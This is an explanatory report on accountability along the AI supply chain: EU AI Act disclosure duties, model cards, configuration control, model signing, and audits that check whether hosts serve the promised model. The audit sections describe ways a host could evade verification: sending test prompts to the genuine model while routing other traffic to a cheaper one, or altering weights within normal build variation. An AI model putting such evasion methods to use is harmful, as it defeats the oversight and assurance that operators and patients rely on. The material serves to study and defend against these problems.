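Some of these restrictions make little sense for safety. A might have to tell a regulator whether its training data covered healthcare, but Annex XII would not entitle B to that entry, even though B is building a medical product. B would also receive no fingerprint to confirm that it had the right copy.

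The form has no field for safety test results, even for regulators. Article 53 requires the regulators' file to include the model's evaluation results, but developers need to supply that file only on request. The AI Office may ask only for the items that it or the national authorities strictly need at the time. So in an ordinary year, perhaps nobody outside A would read its test results.

Developers who sign the Code make extra commitments, set out in the *Transparency Chapter*, a copy of that part of the Code from the non-profit Future of Life Institute. They agree to publish a contact for requests and to answer a downstream provider's request for further necessary information within 14 days, except in unusual circumstances. Without a separate agreement, B's best chance of getting A's prompts and scores is probably a precise request under this commitment, though the request would again be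 subject to trade secrecy.

Article 53 exempts a developer from providing both sets of documents if it releases the model under a free and open-source licence and publishes the weights, the architecture and information on use. The exemption does not cover models with *systemic risk*, which EU law presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. If A published a smaller model on these terms, B could examine the weights but would have no right under Article 53 to A's test results.

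### The gaps a bank found

Companies that build regulated products on another company's model have to prove facts that only the model's developer might know. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, studied this problem with developers and compliance staff at an Italian bank, Intesa Sanpaolo. They examined a hypothetical system that uses another company's language model to read CVs, score applicants and draw up a shortlist. The AI Act classes such recruitment systems as high-risk, so their providers must meet detailed requirements on matters such as data, accuracy and human oversight.

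The team broke those requirements into 94 checklist items and 488 questions. One question is whether the provider can see the whole calculation behind an applicant's score, including the parts that other companies' components carry out. Another is whether a change in the outside model could cause errors. A company using a closed model can test its scores and set up alarms for sudden changes, but some evidence, such as an analysis of which features inside the model drive a score, may require an open model.

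Punzi and colleagues conclude that the system's provider remains legally responsible for conformity but depends on information that the law only partly guarantees. They describe what adapters get under Annex XII as a strict subset of what regulators get under Annex XI. This is nearly right, but the Code's form reserves a few practical items, such as required hardware, for adapters. They also say the form covers known limitations, but its closest entry describes the kinds of system that the model should or should not become part of. B would not learn about indirect descriptions of pain from that entry.

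The study is a legal and technical analysis, so it does not show what a developer would have given the bank if asked. The bank also used the model without fine-tuning it. An operator that fine-tunes a model would need everything the bank needed and more, because it also has to find out what its own training might damage.

For a high-risk system like this one, the Act requires the provider and its supplier to specify in a written agreement what information, technical access and other help the supplier will give. The AI Office may recommend voluntary standard terms for such agreements, but Punzi and colleagues report that it had not yet published any.

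### What developers publish

An adapter with no agreement has to rely mainly on the *model card*, a public description of the model, usually on its download page. Chae and colleagues examined the 500 most-downloaded open-weight models on Hugging Face in January 2026. Of these, 498 (99.6%) had a card and 376 (75.2%) had safety-specific fields.

The safety sections often consisted of general disclaimers, such as that a model "may generate harmful content". They did not describe the tests, the failures the developer had seen or the conditions under which the model became less safe. B therefore could not repeat the tests or use them to measure the effect of fine-tuning. The cards also rarely disclosed which other models had shaped a model's behaviour. If A trained its model on another model's replies, that model's blind spots could carry over to the model used at hospital D without B suspecting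 it.

Chae and colleagues also searched the cards for safety keywords. Their list includes words as general as "capabilities" and "availability", so the counts probably overstate how much safety information the cards contain. They found almost no relationship between a model's downloads and the number of keywords on its card. The number depended much more on the developer. Meta's and Google's cards contained many more keywords than the cards for Alibaba's Qwen models. A popular model may therefore come with very little safety documentation.

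Less popular models often have no card. *Studying AI Act Mentions* (Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold, 2026) found cards for only 66.4% of about three million models on Hugging Face. It also found just over 1,500 references to the AI Act across millions of cards, discussions and change records. The search covered material up to September 2026, a month after the Commission gained the power to fine developers who breach Article 53. The statements about compliance mostly concerned who was responsible and seldom explained how anyone had complied. A card that does not mention the Act is not proof of a breach, since many models are exempt and a developer can send its documents privately.

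The largest companies do not publish enough either. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on 100 kinds of public information. The average score was about 40, down from 58 in 2024. Part of the fall may be because the researchers changed many of the indicators and added companies such as xAI, which scored 14. But some companies clearly became less open. In 2025, for example, AI21 Labs no longer published the computing power and energy it used for training, as it had in 2024.

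Most of the companies published test results for risks and capabilities, but often with too little detail for outsiders to repeat the tests. None adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions, so B cannot tell from public documents whether a high score reflects skill or memorized answers.

IBM scored 95 on the index, so commercial developers can evidently publish far more than most do. The three highest scorers sell mainly to businesses, perhaps because business customers ask for this information. The index measures only what companies make public, but a large customer may well obtain more under contract.

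### Who keeps the records, and for how long

Investigators can use only the records that someone has kept. The AI Act sets separate retention periods for documents and for logs, the automatic records of what a system did. The table shows how these periods would apply if the law classed the hospital's system as high-risk and B were its provider.

| Record | Who keeps it | Minimum period |
|---|---|---|
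| Model documentation, including old versions | A, if it signed the Code | 10 years after the model goes on the market |
| Technical file, quality system documents and declaration of conformity | B | 10 years after the system goes on the market |
| Logs of the system's operation | B for those under its control, and D | Six months |
| Versions and settings served | C | No period specifically for hosts, so the arrangement should set one |

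The ten-year period for B's file comes from the Future of Life Institute's *Article 18*, a copy of the Act's rule on keeping documents. Each EU country must also decide how the documents will stay available if the provider goes bankrupt, which matters for a small company like B. D could protect itself further by asking for a copy of the test results for every version it uses.

The European Commission's *Article 12* requires that high-risk systems be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Providers must keep the logs under their control for at least six months, according to the Future of Life Institute, and the European Commission's *Article 26* sets the same minimum for deployers. These duties are not yet in force. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 26*, the deployers' duties and the rule on technical files take effect in December 2027 or August 2028,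 depending on the type of system.

Six months may be too short for a hospital. Suppose the model fails to forward a patient's message in March, and in November a doctor realises that it described the first signs of a serious illness. B would still have the file showing that the model passed its tests, but D could have lawfully deleted the log of what the model did with the message.

Separating the records would solve this with much less harm to patients' privacy than keeping every message for ten years. C's list of versions, settings and dates contains nothing about patients, so C could keep it for ten years. D could keep the messages for a shorter period and preserve any that an investigation might need. Both would need to use the same message number and time, so that an investigator could match a message to the version that handled it.

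### Secrecy, security and patient privacy

Developers have good reasons to keep some information private. Details of A's training data and methods could help a competitor, and Punzi and colleagues accept that limits on disclosure may be proportionate, even though such limits leave adapters with less evidence. But B mostly needs to know how the model behaves, and A can report that the model misses 7% of indirect descriptions of pain without revealing how A trained it. When B does need to know about the data, a summary is often enough, such as a statement that few of the medical examples came from teenagers.

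B also has confidential information to protect. Its labelled messages may be its most valuable asset, and A might one day sell a competing product to hospitals. This is another reason for B to send a description of the data rather than the data itself, on condition that A uses the description only for safety.

Security is a stronger objection, because attackers could use a list of prompts that defeat a model's refusals. The usual answer is *staged disclosure*, which gives different readers different amounts of detail. Barrett and colleagues recommend publishing much of a model's documentation but accept that developers can omit details such as security vulnerabilities, especially if auditors or similar bodies can see them. In the example, A could publish a summary of its tests, give B the emergency prompts in confidence, and show the prompts that defeat refusals only to an auditor. An attacker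 could do little with a description of pain that the model missed, so security is a poor reason to withhold it from B.

However, an auditor cannot replace disclosure to the adapter. The auditor could confirm that A's tests were sound, but B would still need to know which messages the model misses in order to fix those errors. In addition, Wan and colleagues found that only some developers let outsiders assess their models before release.

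Sharing prompts is risky even between honest partners, because B might train on them, deliberately or not, and then score well without having improved the model. A could give B half of the prompts and keep the rest for a later check.

Chae and colleagues consider a different objection, that compulsory disclosure often fails to inform people and costs a lot to produce. They reply that the evidence for this comes mostly from consumer products, while readers of model documents have technical skills. That is true of B but less true of a small hospital, so whatever B passes on to D should be short. They also acknowledge that developers may report selectively, and suggest outside audits and community testing as checks. Giving adapters the prompts would help too, because a developer is less likely to exaggerate a score that its customers can reproduce.

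Patient privacy mostly limits what D and B can send up the chain. A does not need real messages to learn that the model missed 9 of 150 indirect descriptions of pain, and counts like these reveal little about any one patient unless the groups are very small. If A wants to run a new test on real messages, it can send the test to D, and D can run it on its own computers and return only the scores.

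Examples are harder to share safely. D could remove the names from a missed message and rewrite it, but the original wording may have caused the failure, as everyday wording sometimes did in Shen and colleagues' tests. D would therefore have to check that the model still misses the rewritten message before sending it to A.

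## Configuration control: knowing exactly which model is running

A test result or a fault warning applies only to the version it describes. If developer A warns that one version of its model overlooks strokes, hospital D has to find out whether that version is answering its patients. A *configuration* is the full set of components and settings that determine how a deployed model behaves. Controlling it takes four steps:

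1. Identify every component and setting that can alter the model's behaviour.
2. Fix a *baseline*, a configuration that the parties have tested, approved and recorded, so that they can compare later changes with it.
3. Control changes by deciding who must agree to each one and what they must test first.
4. Keep a record from which an outsider can work out what was running at any given time.

Aviation applies the same discipline to drawings. EASA defines a producer's design data as information the designer has released "in a controlled manner", so a drawing an engineer emailed informally to the factory would not count.

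### The Airbus A380's wiring

In 2006, the A380, the world's largest passenger aircraft, fell two years behind schedule, largely because two Airbus sites were not working from the same design. Hamburg built sections of the fuselage, and Toulouse joined them to the rest of the aircraft. Airbus's chief executive had asked engineers in every country to use one design program, Catia 5. The program fed a *digital mock-up*, a shared 3D model of the whole aircraft. According to The Seattle Times' *Airbus superjumbo mess not just tangled in wires* (2006), the German engineers kept using the older Catia 4 and entered their work into the mock-up in ways that distorted it.

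The mock-up was in effect the baseline, and it was wrong. AIN's *Airbus gets to grips with wire woes* (2006) reports that engineers found brackets that didn't fit and walls where the drawings showed open space. The mock-up also didn't allow for aluminium wiring losing more length in bends than copper does, so a cable running the length of the aircraft could end half a metre short. Designers had been slow to react when airlines changed their specifications, so change control was failing too.

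Airbus gave a narrower explanation, saying that it had introduced the mock-up late and that staff were still learning to use it, according to FlightGlobal's *Full A380 production will not be achieved until 2010*. The Seattle Times blames corporate and national politics as much as the software. The two accounts are compatible, since politics helps explain how one site could keep refusing a common tool.

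FlightGlobal reported that Airbus's parent company, EADS, issued a profit warning of €4.8 billion for 2006 to 2010. Airbus expected to deliver 39 A380s by the end of 2009 instead of 107. *Big plane, big problems* (Schwartz, 2007) reports that about 20 assembled planes had to fly from Toulouse to Hamburg, where workers ripped out the wiring and replaced it by hand. Software that would let the two sites work together was not due until the end of 2008. EADS (2007) reported that its operating profit fell from €2,852 million in 2005 to €399 million in 2006, though the A380 was only one of several causes.

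A and host C could make the same mistake if A tested its model with one serving program and C ran it with another. Each company's records would be accurate, but they would describe different configurations. The error would be harder to notice than Airbus's, where cables that were too short stopped the work, because a badly configured model usually keeps answering.

### What to identify, and who controls it

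A deployed model has at least ten components or settings that can change its behaviour. The table shows who usually controls each one on the three routes from developer to operator, though contracts can assign control differently.

| Item | What it does | Developer's own interface | Fine-tuning on another company's servers | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Determine the model's calculations | Developer | Developer supplies them, server owner runs them | Whoever runs the model |
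| Fine-tuning add-on | Adapts the model to one job | Usually none | Adapter chooses the examples, server owner stores the result | Adapter |
| Tokenizer | Splits text into the numbered pieces that the model reads | Developer | Developer | Developer supplies it, adapter or host can change it |
| Chat template | Marks where each speaker's turn begins and ends | Developer | Server owner | Developer supplies it, adapter or host can change it |
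| System prompt | Gives standing instructions | Deployer, sometimes alongside the developer's own | Adapter and deployer | Adapter, host and deployer |
| Sampling settings | Control how random the replies are | Deployer, within the developer's limits | Adapter or deployer, within the server owner's limits | Adapter, host or deployer |
| Numerical precision | Sets how many bits store each weight | Developer | Server owner | Whoever compresses the model |
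| Serving software | Loads the model and handles requests | Developer | Server owner | Host |
| Filters | Block some messages or replies | Developer, plus any the deployer adds | Server owner, plus any the adapter or deployer adds | Adapter, host and deployer |
| Connected tools | Let the model act, for example by alerting a nurse | Developer and deployer | Adapter and deployer | Adapter, host and deployer |

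If A published its weights and adapter B hired C to run the fine-tuned version, A could not directly control anything in the last column. C could change most of it without B or D noticing.

Even an obscure configuration item can matter. Patodiya found that 26 of the 305 model files in Ollama's official library lacked a field that specifies how the software should split text. Twelve of the 26 were versions of one small coding model. The software fell back on a generic rule that split 6 to 8% of the prompt differently, and these versions solved at most 6 of 15 simple tasks. But the other 14 files worked without the field, so Patodiya did not conclude that its absence caused the poor results. A missing field like this is a reason to test a model before using it.

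### Kimi K2: correct weights, broken tool use

Kimi K2 is an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It is good at *tool calling*, which means writing a structured request for other software to carry out, such as a search. In the hospital example, the model would alert a nurse this way. Moonshot has a benchmark of 4,000 requests to check how well other hosts run Kimi K2. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes what happened when an engineer ran this benchmark with vLLM, an open-source serving program.

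| | Moonshot's own service | vLLM before the fixes | vLLM after the fixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls attempted | 1,286 | 248 | 1,325 |
| Calls that failed the format check | 0 | 30 | 318 |
| Successful calls | 1,286 | 218 | 1,007 |

The engineer traced the failures to three mismatches between vLLM and the model's chat template, and didn't need to change the weights.

1. The template needed a particular parameter before it would add the marker that opens the model's turn. As a security measure, vLLM passed on only the parameters that the model's formatting code explicitly declared, and this was not one of them. vLLM dropped it without an error message, so the model often continued the conversation in plain text and made no call.
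2. When an earlier message had no text, vLLM converted the empty text into a list. The template expected plain text, so it inserted the list's raw code into the prompt.
3. Each Kimi tool call has an identifier in a set format. If earlier messages used another format, the model sometimes imitated it. vLLM then failed to read the identifier and discarded an otherwise valid call.

Moonshot corrected the published template, and the engineer proposed changes to vLLM. Successful calls rose from 218 to 1,007, although the write-up also gives 971 for the later figure. Many of the remaining failures were calls to tools that were not available for that request. Moonshot's own service prevents these with a component called the Enforcer, which limits the model to the available tools, but vLLM had no equivalent at the time.

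The share of attempted calls that succeeded fell from 88% to 76%. A host that monitored only this share would have concluded that the fixes had made the model worse, because the share excludes the main fault, which was calls that the model never attempted. Hospital D could make the same mistake if it counted only the nurse alerts that failed to send, so it also has to count the emergencies for which the model sent no alert.

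Moonshot corrected the template without renaming the model, so two hosts could both truthfully say they were running Kimi K2 when only one had a working copy. A configuration record therefore needs the exact revision of every file. Moonshot's service also rewrites old identifiers before they reach the model. Neither this step nor the Enforcer was part of the published model, so anyone who downloaded it did not get everything that produced Moonshot's perfect score. When A sends B its test results, it should list any such components that B will not receive.

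### Hashes and signatures

A *cryptographic hash* is a short fingerprint that a computer calculates from a file. Changing any part of the file changes the fingerprint, so if C's hash matches B's, C has exactly the file that B sent. A hash alone does not prove who made the file, so B can add a *digital signature*, which only the holder of B's secret key can produce and anyone can check.

Some large companies already sign models. In April 2025, Google released the first stable version of a signing tool, working with the chipmaker NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer (Google, 2025). *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) presented a common signing format two months later. NVIDIA has signed all its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. OpenSSF, the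 open-source security foundation behind the format, has worked with Google's model-sharing site Kaggle on a prototype that signs models automatically when people upload them.

These signatures often don't cover the file that people actually run. Developers sign the full-precision weights, but people who run models on their own computers typically use a compressed version that someone else made. Whoever compressed the model could sign that version, but a dishonest person could also sign a tampered file. To prove that the compressed file came from the developer's weights, somebody has to repeat the compression and get an identical result.

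*What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) examined 198 of the most-downloaded collections of compressed models on Hugging Face. None recorded enough information for an outsider to do this, partly because the file format has no field for the software and hardware that produced the file. Model cards could hold that information, but only 19 of the 198 gave even the version of the compression program.

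Better records would largely solve the problem. Liu and Tsai tried to rebuild files from four collections that disclosed more than most, but they could not reproduce any of the 4-bit files they tried from the published information alone. When they also specified how the compiler had handled certain arithmetic and how many bits each part of the model should get, seven of eight files matched exactly on one common type of processor, and five of eight on another.

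Tampering is harder to detect when untampered copies of a model can differ. Liu and Tsai estimate that an attacker could alter up to about 0.2% of the weights, spread evenly, without exceeding the normal variation between builds. A carefully targeted change could escape their statistical test. They also found a compiler setting that removed the variation on every platform they tested, with almost no loss of quality.

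B can avoid most of this by doing the compression itself, testing the compressed file and signing it. C would then only have to compare hashes. A match would not show that the model was safe or even usable, since the broken files that Patodiya rebuilt exactly matched their recipes' output.

### AI bills of materials

An *AI bill of materials* is a machine-readable list of the components in an AI system, including its models, datasets and software. The two main formats are CycloneDX and SPDX. CycloneDX released its current version, 1.7, in 2025, and Ecma International published the second edition of the matching international standard, *CycloneDX Bill of materials specification* (2025), that December. CycloneDX is now working on version 2.0. SPDX (2026) released a first candidate for version 3.1 in January, for testing only. SPDX's *News & Announcements* (2026) had announced no final version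 by mid-October, and a tool it listed that month still produced version 3.0.1.

The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published voluntary guidelines in May on the minimum contents of such a list. They cover the model's version and hash, its known limitations, the software that runs it and its security controls, and their examples include tokenizers, tools and filters. They have no specific entry for the chat template, system prompt, sampling settings or numerical precision. A list that followed the guidelines could therefore look the same for the working and broken copies of Kimi K2. B and C would need to add these four items.

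In July, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and its partners updated their guidance for all software, *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026). CISA now expects a hash for each component and a signature on the list, but the guidance creates no new legal requirements and leaves any extra items for AI to others. If whoever compiles the list cannot access a component to calculate its hash, the entry should say that the value is unknown. This rule is useful to anyone building on a model that runs on A's servers, because a blank entry could be mistaken for an oversight.

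Complete lists are hard to produce because the underlying information is often missing. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) used an automatic tool to generate lists for 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads each. Every list had the required structure and would pass a program that checks only validity, but the entries on limitations and safety risks were sparse or empty.

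Tracing a fault from a base model to its descendants is also difficult. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) reports that only 29.6% of about 1.9 million models on Hugging Face have a named base model, and 7.1% have named training datasets. Some of the models without a named base model were trained from scratch. But if A announced a fault in its model, a search for models built on it would probably miss many.

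### Silent updates, pinned versions and retirement

An update is *silent* if a model's behaviour changes while its name stays the same. Developers often offer both an *alias*, which points to whichever version they currently prefer, and a *pinned version*, which is meant to stay the same until they retire it. A 2% limit on missed emergencies gives little assurance under an alias, because the model that passed the test may not be the one that answers the next patient.

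Operators who use a model through the developer's own interface have to trust the developer's promise that a pinned version won't change. They can't calculate the hash of a file on the developer's servers, and the promise may not cover the filters and serving software around the model. Operators can check for changes inexpensively by sending the same messages every day with the temperature at zero and comparing the replies. Patodiya repeated 225 such requests on a second machine with the same software and hardware type, and every reply was identical. Replies from busy shared servers can vary slightly even when nobody has changed anything, so a difference would be a reason to question the developer but not proof of an update.

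Pinning a version preserves its faults as well as its strengths. A host that had pinned Kimi K2's files before Moonshot corrected the template would have kept the broken one. Anyone who pins a version therefore needs fault warnings and a way to test and adopt corrections.

Pinned versions also expire. Three months' notice, like OpenAI's, would leave little time for B to fine-tune and test a replacement, D to try it out, and C to install it. If the first attempt failed the 2% limit, the old model could be withdrawn before the new one was ready. Customers of OpenAI's fine-tuning platform would also have to find another platform first, because OpenAI is closing it to new training jobs. With open weights, B could keep the old version indefinitely, but A might stop correcting it.

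### Which changes need whose agreement

If every change needed everyone's consent, C could not run a reliable service, and its staff would be tempted to work around the rules. The arrangement should instead sort changes into classes in advance, by what they could do to the safety properties. A, B, C and D might agree on these:

| Class | Examples | What must happen |
|---|---|---|
| Record | More servers of the same type, running the same files | C logs the change |
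| Notice | A move to another data centre with identical hardware and software | C tells B and D five working days ahead, and either can object |
| Retest | New serving software or hardware, different sampling settings, or any rewording of the system prompt | Whoever makes the change repeats the agreed tests, and B accepts the results before patients use the new configuration |
| Redesign | New weights, fine-tuning, tokenizer, chat template, compression or tools | Only B can make the change. B repeats all the tests, D approves the new baseline, and B informs A |
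| Developer's consent | Removal of a filter that A's safety results depended on | A agrees in writing, and then B follows the steps for a redesign |

The retest class includes routine software updates and small changes of wording because either can change a model's behaviour substantially. Serving software alone stopped most of Kimi K2's tool calls. In Nakao and Takemoto's tests, one sentence added to a system prompt made a medical model refuse nearly all harmless instructions. B can automate most of the retesting once it has a labelled set of messages. A needs to consent only in the last case, because only A knows what its filter was catching, and it can't judge B's other changes better than B can.

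Emergencies need a separate rule. If C's servers fail at night, C should be allowed to return to any baseline that B and D have already approved for this purpose, but not to improvise a new configuration. If C must close a security hole immediately, it could install the fix, alert B and D within the hour, and run the tests the same day. Until the results arrived, D's nurses would read every message themselves.

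This invented record shows a routine change to the hospital's model.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Change 14 | Serving software from version 4.1 to 4.2, to close a minor security hole |
| Requested by | C, March 3 |
| Class | Retest |
| Starting point | Baseline 6, which missed 18 of 1,000 emergency messages |
| Unchanged items | Weights, add-on, tokenizer, template, prompt and filters, confirmed by hash; precision, sampling settings and tools, confirmed from the test server |
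| First test, March 5 | Missed 74 of 1,000; the new software ignored a template parameter, so the model did not attempt some alerts |
| Correction, March 6 | C changed a software setting so that the template receives the parameter |
| Second test, March 6 | Missed 19 of 1,000, within the limit of 20 |
| Approved by | B's safety engineer and C's release manager, March 9 |
| In service | March 10 at 02:00, on all 12 servers, as baseline 7 |
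| Way back | Baseline 6 stays available until April 10 |

The number of servers matters because C might update them in stages, and two patients writing in the same minute could then reach different configurations.

C's servers should automatically calculate the hashes and report the settings whenever they start, because staff may fail to make a record, as happened when someone opened the Alaska Airlines door plug. An auditor who wanted to check change 14 could query any of the 12 servers for its current hashes and settings and compare them with baseline 7.

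## Testing whether the adapted or hosted model still conforms

An auditor can compare hashes to check which files host C has on its servers, but hospital D needs to know how the running model behaves. C might run something other than the model that adapter B delivered, such as a more compressed copy. Or C might run the right model, but B's fine-tuning might have made it worse at recognising emergencies. A test for one of these problems can easily miss the other, so B and D need to compare C's service with a trusted copy of B's model and check whether the rate of missed emergencies is within the 2% limit.

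### The Kimi Vendor Verifier

After Moonshot AI released its K2 Thinking model, users kept reporting odd benchmark scores. Moonshot traced many of them to wrong sampling settings, but it also found widespread differences between its own service and other hosts'. In response, it released a set of tests called the Kimi Vendor Verifier alongside a later model, Kimi K2.6. Moonshot's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* describes the tests.

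1. A settings check confirms that the host enforces the required limits on temperature and similar parameters. A host must pass this check before it goes on to the benchmarks.
2. OCRBench, in which the model reads text in images, takes five minutes and reveals whether image handling works at all.
3. MMMU Pro uses more varied images to check how the host prepares them for the model.
4. AIME 2025, a set of competition mathematics problems, makes the model write very long answers. Errors from compression or faulty memory handling can build up over a long answer and stay hidden in a short one.
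5. A tool-calling test checks whether the model calls tools when it should, and in the right format.
6. SWE-Bench tests the model on complete programming tasks. Moonshot has not published its version, because it depends on a separate protected environment for running code.

Moonshot's own service scored 91.0 on OCRBench, 78.8 on MMMU Pro and 98.4 on AIME, which gives hosts figures to match. The full set of tests took about 15 hours on two servers with eight graphics processors each. A host could run it before a major update, but probably not before every small change.

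The tool-calling test best matches the hospital's needs, because the model alerts a nurse by calling a tool. The open evaluation toolkit EvalScope includes a version of this test, *k2 verifier*, which sends 2,000 of Moonshot's requests to the service being tested and compares each decision whether to call a tool with the one Moonshot's service made. The main score, F1, is twice the number of requests on which both services call a tool, divided by the total number of calls the two make. It is 100% only if both call tools on the same requests.

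Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* reports results from November 15, 2025, for hosts of K2 Thinking. Moonshot's own service made 1,958 tool calls, and the host Fireworks made 1,703. Every Fireworks call had the right format, so Fireworks would have passed a format check perfectly. But it made 13% fewer calls than Moonshot, so its F1 score could not have exceeded 93% even if all its calls matched Moonshot's.

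A low score does not always mean that a host is at fault. Moonshot listed its own faster service, Turbo, as at least 73% similar to its standard one, although the two made almost the same number of calls. The test ran at a temperature of 1.0, so chance probably changed some decisions. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) reports that some hosts of Kimi K2 scored only 61 to 72%. Those scores are a reason to investigate, but they are not far below the 73% listed for Turbo.

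Moonshot also gives hosts early access to new models so they can find faults before customers do, and it works with the developers of vLLM and other serving programs to fix the causes. It has promised a public leaderboard of hosts' results, though its announcement lists only its own scores. Publishing the results would help small customers most, because a hospital, for example, can't run a test that takes 15 hours of server time on every host it considers.

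B could build a much smaller verifier for C. It would check the settings, send C 1,000 messages, and compare the nurse alerts one by one with those from B's own copy of the model.

### Comparing output distributions

A model's benchmark score can stay the same when its configuration changes. Comparing *output distributions*, the probabilities a language model assigns to every possible next word or part of a word, is more sensitive. Compression or a different chat template shifts these probabilities, often without changing which word is most likely.

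Gao, Wang and Yu (2026), in *Token Arena*, turn this comparison into a fidelity score. They send 1,024 fixed prompts to a host at temperature zero and calculate:

F(e) = 100 × (1 − KL(Pₑ, P₁) / Z)

- F(e) is the fidelity of e, an *endpoint*: one host's particular version of a model, with its precision, settings and region.
- Pₑ is the set of probabilities that the endpoint produces on the prompts.
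- P₁ is the set that the developer's own service produces on the same prompts.
- KL is the symmetrised *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, which measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. It is zero if they are identical, and it counts the gap in both directions, so swapping the two sets makes no difference.
- Z is a scaling constant that Gao and colleagues set using separate data.

Suppose at one point in a reply the developer's model gives "nurse" a probability of 90% and "doctor" 10%, while the host's copy gives 80% and 20%. The divergence is 0.037 in one direction and 0.044 in the other, or 0.081 in total. If 0.081 were the average over all the prompts and Z were 1, fidelity would be about 92.

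Gao and colleagues call an endpoint faithful if it scores 99.5 or above, drifted if it scores between 95 and 99.5, and quantised or modified if it scores below 95. They compared 19 endpoints for gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, against a full-precision reference service from the chip company Cerebras. The 13 full-precision endpoints averaged 99.7. The six that stored weights in 8 bits or carried labels such as "Turbo" averaged 92.1. These six also scored 5.5 points lower than the full-precision group on one mathematics benchmark and 9 points lower on a harder one, but there was no gap on simple general-knowledge tests.

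The hosts had labelled those six endpoints themselves, so the experiment shows only that the score separates known versions of a model, which is easier than catching a host that hides which version it serves. The score also requires the probabilities, which not every host reveals. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) reports that Amazon's Bedrock did not reveal them in March 2025.

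Karvonen and colleagues need only the host's text, provided that the tester has the weights. Their method, DiFR, can work like this:

1. The tester sends prompts at temperature zero, so the host's model should always choose the most probable word.
2. The tester feeds each prompt and reply through a trusted copy of the model. The copy processes the whole reply at once, which is faster than writing it.
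3. At each word, the tester measures how much the trusted copy preferred its own first choice to the word the host returned. The gap is zero wherever they agree.
4. The tester averages the gaps, capping extreme values, and compares the result with scores from copies altered in known ways, such as a 4-bit version.

In November 2025, they audited five public services for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B this way, using 2,000 prompts and about 500,000 *tokens* (words or parts of words) from each service.

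| Service | How far from the full-precision copy | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|
| Groq | Very close | It advertises nearly full precision |
| Silicon Flow | About as far as an 8-bit copy | It advertises 8-bit weights |
| Cerebras and DeepInfra | Further | Both used an older chat template and system prompt, which probably explains much of the gap |
| Hyperbolic | Further | Not established |

Karvonen and colleagues stress that a high score indicates a different configuration, not necessarily a worse model. This limitation matters less for the hospital because the chat template is part of its approved baseline. If C used an older template, the audit should flag it even if patients never noticed.

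B can run such an audit because it holds the weights. D could do so only if B gave it a copy of the weights or paid someone else to run the audit. If the model ran on developer A's servers and A kept the weights private, only A could check it. Developers have good reason to check their own services. Karvonen and colleagues cite a 2025 fault in Anthropic's own service that made its models insert Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions and went undetected for weeks.

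### What these audits miss

Small changes in precision are hard to detect from text alone. Cai and colleagues trained classifiers to distinguish the replies of four full-precision models from those of their 8-bit copies, but accuracy was about 49% to 52%, no better than guessing. In earlier research, the same approach had told entirely different models apart about 98% of the time. Detection is much easier with access to the weights, which let Karvonen and colleagues reliably identify a 4-bit copy from about 300 tokens, and 8-bit storage of the model's working memory from a few thousand.

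Even their method can miss small faults. Different hardware and software introduce harmless variation, and a tester who accepts all of it can't detect faults of the same size. In a test of one Qwen model on mixed hardware, the standard version of DiFR failed to detect that the temperature was 1.1 instead of 1.0. Matching the host's hardware solved this, so C should tell B which processors it uses.

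*Mixed routing*, in which a host sends only some requests to a cheaper model, is harder to detect than a complete replacement because the promised model still answers most of an auditor's messages. Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, detect it by asking for random numbers or strings, since each model tends to produce some more often than others, in its own pattern. When a substitute answered 30% of requests, they detected it 85% of the time on average, with false alarms in 1.7% of cases. These figures cover only pairs of models whose patterns differ clearly enough, and detecting a substitute that answers a smaller share would take more requests.

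A service can also vary over time without any intent to deceive. *Ventor-QTest* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) collected 20 long passages from each of seven services offering a DeepSeek model, including DeepSeek's own. StreamLake had the smallest typical deviation from the expected behaviour, but its worst passage was the second most extreme. An auditor who tested StreamLake once would probably have seen nothing unusual.

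Testing is hardest when the host can recognise test traffic. If the test prompts are public, the host can send them to the genuine model and all other prompts to a cheaper one. Wu and colleagues point out that keeping the prompts secret only delays this, because a host that sees them repeatedly can learn to spot them. Requests for random numbers and runs of identical prompts stand out, and so do tests at temperature zero if customers normally use another setting.

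Cai and colleagues suggest *trusted execution environments*, protected areas of a processor that can prove which software is running inside them. These would give much stronger evidence, but the host has to install them. Meanwhile, D could mix test messages with patients' messages, using the same format and account. D would keep a private list of the test messages' numbers so that its nurses don't try to find the fictional patients.

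Audits also flag too many differences. All six outside services that Wu and colleagues tested differed detectably from DeepSeek's own, and Zhang and colleagues flagged 14 of 15 pairs of hosts that offered the same model. The differences that Wu and colleagues measured were almost unrelated to the services' scores on a hard science benchmark. If nearly every host differs from the reference, a difference alone doesn't show whether C's service is acceptable.

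Counting missed emergencies on the live service can decide that, and it can also reveal mixed routing. Suppose C sent one message in ten to a cheaper model that missed 20% of emergencies, and the rest to B's model, which missed 1.8%. The service as a whole would miss 3.6%, and a large enough test would detect the increase even if nobody knew the cause.

### Measuring drift after fine-tuning

B's own changes need a before-and-after comparison of the model's behaviour. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026), published in October, describes a method for this. The method involves checking a behavioural test against itself before trusting its results, as technicians do with a laboratory scale.

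The tester first runs a *null test*, putting the same questions to the same model twice. The true difference is zero, so any gap is noise. Across 40 model versions and settings, Kaplan's two runs typically differed by about 3 percentage points on one set of questions. A tester who skipped this step could easily mistake a 3-point gap caused by noise for a real change.

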